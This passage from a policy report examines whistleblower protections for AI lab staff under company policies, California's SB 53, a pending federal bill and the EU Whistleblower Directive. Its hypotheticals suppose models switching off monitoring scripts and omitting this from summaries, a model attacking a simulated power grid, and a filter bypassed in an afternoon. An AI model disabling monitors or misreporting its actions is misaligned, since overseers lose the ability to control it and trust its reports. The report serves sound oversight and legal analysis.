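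There is reason to doubt Google's score for protecting responsible disclosure to the media. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 10 each. By July 2026, Anthropic had published its policy and OpenAI had revised its own, and their scores had fallen to 0 and 5 respectively, while Google's was still 10. The institute may have marked more strictly the second time, but Google's answers are also hard to reconcile. It claimed to protect staff broadly when they go to outside parties, including journalists, yet acknowledged clauses that limit public disclosure. A separate evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, cited by AIWI, put Google among the bottom three.

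Even the scores for published policies need checking against the text. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for prompt acknowledgement and feedback, although the policy's deadlines for these apply only to misconduct. It gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, which the policy clearly describes.

### The campaign for publication, and what staff think

AIWI launched a campaign in July 2025 to get AI companies to publish their policies, and more than 35 signatories joined. The campaign page, AIWI's *AI Companies*, distinguishes three levels of transparency. At Level 0 a company discloses little more than that a policy exists. Level 1 requires the full text, including:

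- who may report and what they may report
- who investigates, how independent they are, and by when they must reply
- how to appeal
- what rights staff have to approach authorities or the public
- a clear statement that the policy gives individuals enforceable rights

Level 2 adds evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation, and how many people who filed reports later left the company. AIWI credits OpenAI with Level 1, which seems generous, since AIWI's review found that OpenAI had not made its promises clearly enforceable.

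Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company, which AIWI declined to name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies. They seem to have little to lose by publishing them, because a description of who reads complaints and how quickly they reply contains no trade secrets.

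The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies in the 2026 index zero for measuring effectiveness, as none published counts or outcomes that satisfied it. Anthropic came closest by informally sharing some information about use of its channel in a review with METR. The institute names Microsoft, which it did not grade, as a company that publishes annual whistleblowing statistics. Microsoft is so large that a total would reveal little about AI models unless it counted reports about them separately. Publishing such statistics is fairly common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on their cases.

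A laboratory that received no reports in a year might have had no problems, or its staff might have been afraid to report them. A staff survey could help to tell which. The Future of Life Institute considers it good practice for a company to show, through an anonymous survey, that at least 70% of staff feel able to raise safety concerns without fear.

AIWI has interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies and run an anonymous survey. It concludes that a large share of insiders do not know or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using official channels. A former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when an employee took internal reporting training, which would deter the people with something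 to report.

The campaign page doesn't give the survey's sample size or response rate, or explain how AIWI found its respondents. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a whistleblower group's survey, so the results show that these fears exist in the laboratories but not how common they are.

### Whether to report internally at all

The companies' argument for internal reporting is strongest when managers do not yet know about the problem. The log of a long test makes little sense to someone who doesn't know how the test was set up. A colleague who does know can read it the same afternoon and stop the run, without confidential information leaving the company. OpenAI wants to hear concerns internally so that it can "understand issues early". Transformer says that a channel employees trust may keep them from taking their documents elsewhere.

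The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because such laws could expose trade secrets. That argument is weaker when employees would report to a regulator that can keep those secrets confidential. Anthropic's record is mixed, since it openly supported the California law that now requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel.

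Critics worry most about what happens to the person who reports. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, because the lawyers need not tell the government anything. As AIWI explains, the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* that the main federal statute protecting financial whistleblowers from retaliation does not cover people who report only within their company.

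AIWI also cites two figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Three quarters of successful whistleblowers first reported internally, and 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. The two figures probably describe different groups, since successful whistleblowers are few and unusual. If they described the same group, people who reported internally first would suffer retaliation about six times as often as the others (0.95/0.75 against 0.05/0.25), but the true ratio could be quite different. It is still plausible that people who report internally first suffer more retaliation, since an employer cannot punish someone for a confidential report it doesn't know about.

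An internal report quickly informs managers who have missed a danger, but if they already know about it and have decided to accept it, they mainly learn from the report who objects. AIWI therefore advises employees to consider, before reporting, how likely it is that senior management is unaware of the issue and whether the report would conflict with the company's commercial aims.

### Help from outside the company

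An employee who is unsure which situation applies can get advice before telling anyone at work. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer first, and its Contact Hub puts people in touch with specialised nonprofits and lawyers who work for free. It also offers grants towards legal defence and guidance on digital privacy. Psst, a nonprofit whose co-founder Jennifer Gibson helped review OpenAI's 2024 policy, supports whistleblowers across the technology industry.

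AIWI's Third Opinion service lets an insider put a technical question anonymously to independent experts, whom the insider and AIWI choose together, without revealing confidential information. The engineer in the example could ask whether it is alarming for a model to switch off a monitor and omit this from its summary, or whether faulty test software often produces the same pattern. The experts could not confirm that the model had done this, because the engineer could not show them the log.

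## California's whistleblower rules for frontier AI and the proposed federal law

A laboratory can change its reporting policy at any time, and its employees may be unable to enforce it. Since January 2026, a California statute, SB 53, has barred developers of the largest AI models from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. A bill in Congress would protect far more people, but it was still pending in November 2026. Neither the statute nor the bill covers an employee who takes the same information to a newspaper.

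### The older law and its gap

California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5* (2026), an employer may not prevent an employee from giving information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a breach of a statute or regulation, but is protected even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

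*Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice from California State University, Dominguez Hills, adds unsafe working conditions to the subjects a report can cover. That includes dangers to staff, but not dangers to the public from a model whose release breaks no law.

SB 53 narrows this gap in two ways. It lets some employees report a catastrophic danger whether or not the company has broken a law. It also imposes new duties on developers, and any employee can report a breach of those duties under section 1102.5.

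### Who can report, and which dangers count

Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists 1 January 2026 as the date California's SB 53 takes effect. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The ban on retaliating against whistleblowers applies to all frontier developers, but only large ones must run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

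The new protection applies to a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An evaluator who tests models for dangerous capabilities clearly qualifies. A security engineer who guards a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, probably does too, because a theft of weights that causes harm is a critical safety incident. An engineer who keeps the training computers running probably doesn't, even if that engineer reads the same logs as the evaluator. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees.

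The danger must be a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
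- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Lawmakers excluded risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere and from lawful federal government activity. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

These thresholds exclude many dangers. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical employee who found that a model could do tens of millions of dollars of damage through cyberattacks. SB 53's damage threshold is more than ten times as high, so the employee could not report the danger as catastrophic unless it also threatened more than 50 people. The employee might still be able to report the company for misstating its test results, if the misstatement concerned its compliance with its own safety framework.

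Harm that builds up over many separate conversations is also hard to fit into the definition, because SB 53 counts only deaths, injuries and losses from a single incident. This matters for child safety, since a chatbot usually harms children one at a time. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

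The definition is broader about model size. Under SB 53's employee provisions, the risk can come from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including one too small to count as a frontier model. Staff can therefore report dangers from a small model even though the developer has few duties for it under the act.

### The duties that make a breach reportable

A covered employee can also report a violation of the act's transparency rules. These rules require a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable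 schedule it chooses.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

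One kind of critical safety incident, which need not have hurt anyone, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model switches off a monitoring script during a routine coding task and leaves this out of its summary, a company could argue that the episode doesn't show such a risk. The statute lets companies wait to report such anomalies until their meaning is fairly clear, but Delaney and colleagues recommend reporting them before anyone knows what they mean.

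### Recipients and contracts

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate the problem. The employee can use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. A frontier developer may not adopt or enforce a policy or contract that prevents these reports, and it must notify covered employees of their rights. OpenAI withdrew its exit terms voluntarily in 2024, but California law now forbids such terms to the extent that they block these reports.

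The list of recipients omits the Office of Emergency Services, although developers send their incident reports there and members of the public can too. The new protection would therefore not apply to an evaluator who reported a critical safety incident to the office, even though it might well seem the obvious place to report one. The evaluator would have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency but requires a suspected breach of law. The omission may be a drafting oversight, but until a court or the legislature resolves it, writing to the attorney general is safer.

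### The anonymous channel and its timetable

A large frontier developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the transparency rules. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use this process. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused in the report.

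When a covered employee makes a qualifying report, SB 53 provides for regular updates and guarantees that the report reaches the directors. OpenAI's published policy does neither for AI safety concerns. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, counts the protection of internal reporting among the law's useful features. The quarterly rule is probably the most valuable part of that protection, because a manager can no longer lawfully keep such a report from the directors.

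But the timetable is slow compared with model releases. Suppose an evaluator files a report on 4 January about a model due for release on 15 January. The first update is due in early February. If the directors received their last batch of reports on 31 December, they may not see this one until the end of March. If the report describes a critical safety incident that the company discovered on 4 January, the company has until 19 January to tell the state, unless lives are in imminent danger. SB 53 does not require the company to postpone the release while it investigates.

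The law also lets the company choose the investigator. The investigator doesn't have to be independent of the team that built the model, and the law provides no appeal.

### Proving retaliation

Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost no one could prove that the executive's dismissal in January was retaliation. SB 53 therefore shifts part of the burden of proof. The employee must show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons.

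Clear and convincing evidence is a much harder standard to meet than the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. If a judge thinks it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway, the company would win under the ordinary standard but should lose under SB 53, because 60% is well short of clear and convincing. Courts don't put exact percentages on these standards, so the figure is only illustrative.

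The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 could use this rule only if they had made a protected report.

An employee can also ask a court for a temporary order before the case is decided. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. This matters for detection as well as fairness, since colleagues who see an evaluator lose a job may keep quiet about what they find. An appeal does not suspend the order, but the employer can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. An employee who wins the case can recover reasonable legal fees.

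### Three reporters with the same evidence

Suppose an evaluator at a large frontier developer in San Francisco lets an unreleased model act unsupervised in a simulation of a regional power grid. The model breaks into the control system and shuts the grid down. Engineers estimate that a real attack would cause several billion dollars of damage. The company adds a filter to block such requests, but the evaluator gets past it in an afternoon. The company still plans to release the model next week, and it has broken no law, having run every test its published framework requires and described the results accurately.

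The evaluator writes to the attorney general and attaches the log. SB 53 protects this report because the evaluator's job is to assess such risks and the log gives them reasonable cause to believe that the release poses a specific and substantial danger.

An engineer who maintains the company's billing software finds the same log in a shared folder and also writes to the attorney general. The engineer isn't a covered employee, so the new protection doesn't apply. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect the engineer either, because the engineer has no reason to think the company has broken a law. So the company could dismiss the engineer without violating either provision.

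If the published framework had instead promised that an outside organisation would test the model before release, and the company had skipped that step to save time, the company would have violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. Section 1102.5 would therefore protect the engineer. SB 53 expressly preserves that protection for employees outside safety work.

A second evaluator sends the log to a newspaper. Neither provision covers disclosures to the press, so this evaluator has no protection under either one, even if the company skipped the test.

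| Who reports, and to whom | Company broke no law | Company skipped a test its framework required |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, to the attorney general | Protected by SB 53 | Protected by SB 53 and section 1102.5 |
| Engineer outside safety work, to the attorney general | Not protected | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| Evaluator, to a newspaper | Not protected | Not protected |

The engineer's position is weaker in practice than the table suggests. An engineer outside safety work may not have read the framework closely enough to notice a skipped test. The engineer also can't easily learn whether the company reported an incident to the state, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. An engineer who sees an alarming log and merely assumes that the company hid it may not have reasonable cause to believe it did.

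An evaluator who writes to the attorney general and, a month later, to a newspaper would also be in a difficult position. The first report remains protected, but the company could say it dismissed the evaluator for the leak. If it has consistently dismissed leakers before, it might well meet even the "clear and convincing evidence" standard.

### What the attorney general can do, and what the public will learn

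SB 53 protects the first evaluator's report about a lawful but dangerous release, but it doesn't give the attorney general power to stop the release. The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks the transparency rules for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. In the version of the example where the company breaks no rule, the attorney general can't seek a penalty.

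The attorney general can pass an employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. One of those bodies might have powers the attorney general lacks, or might persuade the company to wait. SB 53 sets no deadline for reading the report and doesn't require the attorney general to investigate it.

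From 1 January 2027 the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the employee reports the office has reviewed. It will contain only anonymised totals and similar information, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, public safety or the reporting employee's confidentiality. The Office of Emergency Services must produce a similar report on critical safety incidents from the same date.

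There are no official figures yet on how often employees have used the new law, and their reports are exempt from public records requests. The public would usually learn of a retaliation lawsuit sooner, because court filings are generally public. The attorney general's duty extends only to reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed, so the yearly totals could omit the billing engineer's letter and any report that nobody has opened yet.

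### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (US Congress, 2025), S. 1792, on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would apply to current and former employees and contractors. It doesn't limit protection to companies above a certain size or to safety staff, so a billing engineer would have the same rights as a model evaluator.

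One of the two subjects the federal bill covers is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's defences against foreign spies concerned this kind of vulnerability. SB 53 covers the theft of a model mainly when it leads to physical harm or property damage, or creates a catastrophic risk.

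The bill defines an "AI violation" as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths or sum of money, so a danger to children who use a chatbot could qualify. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that people who report would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law.

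The wording about a failure to respond might not cover first reports. An evaluator who reports a danger the day after finding it is reporting the danger itself, before the company has had time to respond badly, and an employer might argue that this report falls outside the definition. A court might reject that argument because it would leave the earliest and most useful reports unprotected, but Congress could avoid the question by covering the danger as well as the response.

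Under the bill, people could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the United States attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. Within the company, they could report to a supervisor or to someone they reasonably believe can deal with the problem. The list does not include journalists or the public. The bill would protect only "lawful" acts, so it may not cover an employee who copies confidential files to support a report.

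### Contracts, arbitration and remedies in the bill

Employees could not sign away their rights under S. 1792 in a contract. Employers also could not require them to go through arbitration first, a private procedure that keeps many employment disputes out of court. A departing employee who had signed an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could still report to Congress and sue if the company retaliated.

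But the bill does not directly forbid companies from offering such an agreement. Its ban on retaliation applies when an employer punishes someone for a report. If a company threatens to cancel a departing employee's shares and the employee signs and says nothing, there has been no report to retaliate against. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes the chilling effect of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements. To prevent this, AIWI proposes a ban on employers impeding or discouraging protected reports, modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission rule that whistleblowers invoked against OpenAI in 2024.

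Someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had made no final decision after 180 days, the person could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. Those who win would get their job back with the seniority they would have had, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The doubled pay might still be far less than the value of lost shares, though the court could award further damages.

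Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for bringing a claim. That period applies to lawsuits, which are also subject to a limit of three years from when the person learned the relevant facts. The initial complaint to the Department of Labor follows the procedure of an aviation whistleblower law, which allows 90 days, so someone who relies on the six-year period could lose the claim.

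Unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, the bill does not give people who report a share of any penalty. Legal 500 notes that a separate law, the False Claims Act, may reward someone who exposes fraud against the government. That would help an employee whose company lied to a federal customer about its model, but not one who reports a danger that the company described honestly.

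AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes letting courts issue temporary orders when there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation, as California law already does. It also proposes protecting public disclosure when internal or external reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This protection resembles the exception in European Union law.

The case for that amendment is strongest when an authority has had a report for weeks and done nothing, because the second evaluator in the example might then have no other way to warn the power grid's operators. The word "futile" is a problem, however, because an employee who distrusts the government could decide on the first day that reporting to it was pointless and send a newspaper a log full of attack methods. Limiting the exception to what the public needs to know, without technical details that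 would help an attacker, would reduce that risk, but journalists might then have less evidence to check the story.

### The attempt to pass the bill

Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but his bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, chaired by Bill Cassidy. The Judiciary Committee reports that 22 groups wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill. According to Legal 500, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, before Congress went into recess. This procedure avoids a long debate and a recorded vote, but a single senator can block it.

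The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. Legal 500 does not name anyone who objected. A senator who objects under this procedure does not necessarily oppose whistleblower protection, since senators also object to demand changes or a proper debate.

Supporters will have to reintroduce Grassley's bill unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and the president signs it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Support from both parties gives a new version a reasonable chance, but it will compete with other AI bills for time.

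### Whether federal law should replace California's

Federal pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state law on the same subject. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. S. 1792 contains no clause that displaces state law, so it would most likely operate alongside California's rules. Attempts to set a single national policy on AI are the greater risk to those rules.

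In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order also told the Department of Commerce to develop a policy restricting certain broadband funding for states with such laws. The administration argued that a patchwork of state rules would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. Governors and lawmakers of both parties objected to the funding threats and questioned the order's legal basis. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said that "an executive order can't block states". The order can lead to lawsuits and put financial pressure on states, but it does not repeal their laws.

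Congress could do so through the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a House bill by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican who also co-sponsors the whistleblower bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan was reworking it in November so that it would override only state AI laws that are less strict. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

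A federal minimum of this kind would probably leave most of California's employee rules in place. But it may be hard to tell whether SB 53 or S. 1792 is stricter, because SB 53 lets employees seek temporary court orders and use an anonymous internal channel, which S. 1792 lacks, while S. 1792 would protect more people and cover disclosures on more subjects. If Congress combined the two bills, a court would probably have to compare the state and federal protections provision by provision, unless Congress expressly preserved state whistleblower rights.

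Broader pre-emption could also harm employees whom SB 53's own whistleblower section does not cover. If Congress cancelled California's transparency duties but left its general labour law alone, a company that skipped a test it had promised in its framework might no longer be breaking any law. The billing engineer would then lose the protection of section 1102.5, even though that section would still be in force.

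The argument against a patchwork of state laws has some force for rules about testing or releasing a model, because a company can't easily build a different model for each state. California's lawmakers accepted a version of this argument in SB 53, which bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The argument is weaker for whistleblower protection. A company can comply with every state's ban on retaliation by not punishing anyone who reports a danger, and it can offer the strictest state's internal channel to all its staff. A federal law would still help employees outside California, who may have no comparable protection, but Congress can protect them without reducing the protection Californians have.

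## The European Union's reporting route to the AI Office

In the Californian example, an engineer outside safety work could lose their job for reporting a danger that broke no law, and nobody who went to a newspaper had any protection. European law covers many more people and protects disclosure to the press under certain conditions. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. People can send these reports anonymously to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the Union's executive) that supervises general-purpose models. But the law protects only people who report a suspected breach, and it does little for laboratory staff in the United States.

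### Article 87 and the Whistleblower Directive

Article 87 of the AI Act, a single sentence reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies an older law to the reporting of infringements of the Act and the protection of people who report them. That law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. It required each member state to pass national law meeting a common minimum by December 2021. A tester who lost a job in Dublin for reporting an infringement would therefore sue under Irish law.

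The AI Act took effect in stages, and Article 87 appears to apply from 2 August 2026. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* places the article in Chapter IX. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Chapter IX among the exceptions.

Those amendments came from the "Digital Omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Its recitals, which explain the changes, confirm the general date and mention no change to whistleblower protection. The delay still matters to insiders, because a company cannot breach the postponed duties before they apply. The duties for providers of general-purpose models, including frontier models,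 have applied since August 2025.

### Who has protection

The Directive protects employees, self-employed contractors, trainees, shareholders, directors and people who work for suppliers. It also protects former staff, job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment, anyone who helped a person make a report, and colleagues and relatives who might suffer at work because of the report. The protection for former staff probably explains why OpenAI's reporting policy covers them in the EU but not elsewhere.

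A person does not have to work on safety to qualify. The billing engineer from the Californian example would qualify in Dublin if they had reasonable grounds to believe the log they found revealed a breach.

A company that sells a model in the Union must obey the AI Act wherever it trained the model, but its staff elsewhere do not gain the Whistleblower Directive's protection. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), people outside the Union may report to the AI Office, but only those whose contracts fall under EU law are protected from retaliation. An evaluator in San Francisco could send the AI Office the same log as a colleague in Dublin but would have to rely on American law for protection. California's SB 53 does not name foreign regulators among the recipients of protected reports. AIWI suggests that the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme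 might protect some American staff if their information also shows that the company misled shareholders, but they would need to follow a separate procedure.

### The reporting tool

The AI Office opened its reporting channel on 24 November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* invites reports from people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the office supervises. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* lists prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models among the subjects people can report on. The tool also accepts information about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", which covers much more than breaches of the Act.

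A person who reports anonymously gets a secure inbox where officials can leave questions, for instance about how a test was set up. The person can answer them and follow the case without giving a name.

Three designated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI thinks these rules look promising but says it cannot verify how they work in practice. It is not a disinterested judge, since it advised the AI Office while the office was drafting the rules. Even if the office kept a whistleblower's name secret, asking the company for the log of one particular test would expose someone on a small team, because few people would have known about the test.

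An insider also has to choose the right form. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the AI Office runs two other channels, one for general complaints and one for companies that build products on someone else's model, and both require a name.

According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and says within 14 whether it is competent to handle the case. Its deadline for reporting on what it has done is three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

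For its first eight months, the tool offered confidentiality but little legal protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's warning to users that the law did not yet protect them from retaliation for breaking a non-disclosure agreement by reporting a breach of the AI Act. AIWI argued that the Directive already covered the Act because the Act was a product safety law. Pingen reports the more cautious official position that existing law protected some reports about matters such as product safety, privacy and information security.

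The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the tool has received. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly figures on reports to their national authorities and the investigations that followed, if those figures are available centrally. This requirement does not cover the AI Office because it is not a national authority.

### Choosing between the company, an authority and the press

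Under the Directive, people may report a breach inside the company first or go directly to an authority. Member states must encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation, but it remains optional.

A company with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel and put an impartial person or department in charge of following up. It must acknowledge a report within seven days. Within three months of the acknowledgement, it must tell the person who made the report what it has done or plans to do, and why. OpenAI's general policy has no deadline for AI safety concerns, but an employer cannot use its own policy to limit rights under the Directive.

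A national authority must also acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in duly justified cases. If another authority is responsible for the matter, the national authority must forward the report and tell the person who made it.

The Directive protects a person who makes information public in any of these situations:

- They reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and no appropriate action followed within the deadline.
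- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is itself involved.

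National rules on press freedom may protect some people who go directly to journalists, whether or not they meet these conditions.

Someone who qualifies for the Directive's protection is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. They remain liable for any crime they committed to get the information, such as breaking into a computer. No employment contract can remove these rights. The Directive also treats a threat as retaliation, so exit papers like OpenAI's old ones could be unlawful even if the company never carried out the threat.

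In court, the person need only show that they made a report or disclosure and then suffered harm, such as dismissal. The court presumes that the two are connected, and the employer must prove that it had duly justified grounds for its action. California law requires the employee to prove more, but it also requires "clear and convincing" proof from the employer, a standard that the Directive does not set.

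### A tester who hears nothing

In a hypothetical case, a tester in Dublin works for a company whose most advanced model is on sale across the Union. During a safety test, the model switched off its monitoring in 12 of 100 runs. The company's documentation for the AI Office gives the number as zero, and the tester has an email in which a manager asks a colleague to leave out the failed runs. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and mitigate large-scale risks, so the tester has good reason to suspect a breach. The Whistleblower Directive also covers information about attempts to conceal a breach.

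The tester reports this to the company on 7 September 2026. The company should acknowledge the report by 14 September and give feedback by 14 December, but the tester hears nothing. On 15 December the tester wants to call a newspaper.

Going to the press after the company's silence would be too early, because an authority must also have had time to act, unless one of the exceptions for danger or a hopeless report applies. So the tester writes to a national authority that day. The table compares this sequence with reporting directly to the authority. It assumes the authority's months begin on the day of the report, although the Directive does not specify this.

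| Step | Company first | Directly to the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the company | 7 September 2026 | None |
| Company's feedback due | 14 December 2026 | None |
| Report to the authority | 15 December 2026 | 7 September 2026 |
| Authority's acknowledgement due | 22 December 2026 | 14 September 2026 |
| Authority's feedback due | 15 March 2027 | 7 December 2026 |
| Feedback due in a justified longer case | 15 June 2027 | 7 March 2027 |

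The tester lost 99 days by waiting for the company, though the Directive did not require the wait. The tester could have written to the authority on 15 September, once the company had missed its first deadline.

If the authority does not respond either, the tester can go to the press after 15 March with a fairly strong claim to protection. The claim is weaker if the authority replies that it has opened an investigation and needs more time. The test under the Directive is whether the authority took appropriate action, and a court might find that an ongoing investigation is enough.

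The Directive gives people who report to an EU body, such as the AI Office, the same protection as people who report to a national authority. But it defines a "competent authority" as a national one, and the deadlines after which someone may go to the press are those for companies and national authorities. The company's lawyers could therefore argue that no length of silence from the AI Office entitles the tester to go public. A court may well reject this argument because it would weaken the equal protection that the Directive promises. Until one does, a cautious tester would also send the report to a national authority.

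The exceptions could allow the tester to go public much earlier. If the company announced in October that the model would run the control room of a chemical plant from the following Monday, the tester could reasonably see an imminent danger and call a journalist at once. Without such a plan, the company would say that nobody was hurt when the monitor was switched off during a test. The manager's email suggests that evidence may disappear, which might justify skipping the authority. That argument is weaker if the tester has copies of the logs, because the authority could then act even if the company deleted its own.

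The tester should also be careful about what they give the newspaper. The two figures and the email reveal the concealment. The prompts that led the model to switch off its monitoring probably aren't needed to reveal it, so the tester could lose protection if the prompts are published.

### What the AI Office can do with a report

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission says the Office can evaluate models, request information and measures from providers, and apply sanctions. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that before that date Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said requests for information and, where necessary, for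 access to models would become mandatory.

In the tester's case, the office could demand the records of all 100 runs and repeat the test on the model, an independent check that California's officials don't have. A European official can use an employee's report to decide which records to ask for, then compare those records with what the company submitted.

The AI Office has additional powers over some finished products, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model. The European Union's Digital Omnibus provides for on-site inspections, fines, and orders to withdraw such systems from the market. According to PPC Land, the maximum fine for most infringements of the AI Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

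It is less clear whether the office has enough people. Agence Europe counts 40 of the office's 140 staff as working on AI safety, and they have much to do besides reading insiders' reports. A panel of 60 independent experts can help with technical questions. The Digital Omnibus calls on the Commission to provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise for the office to do its work within a reasonable time. When the tool opened, AIWI warned that the office had yet to prove it could enforce the Act, and the office's powers are still just a few months old.

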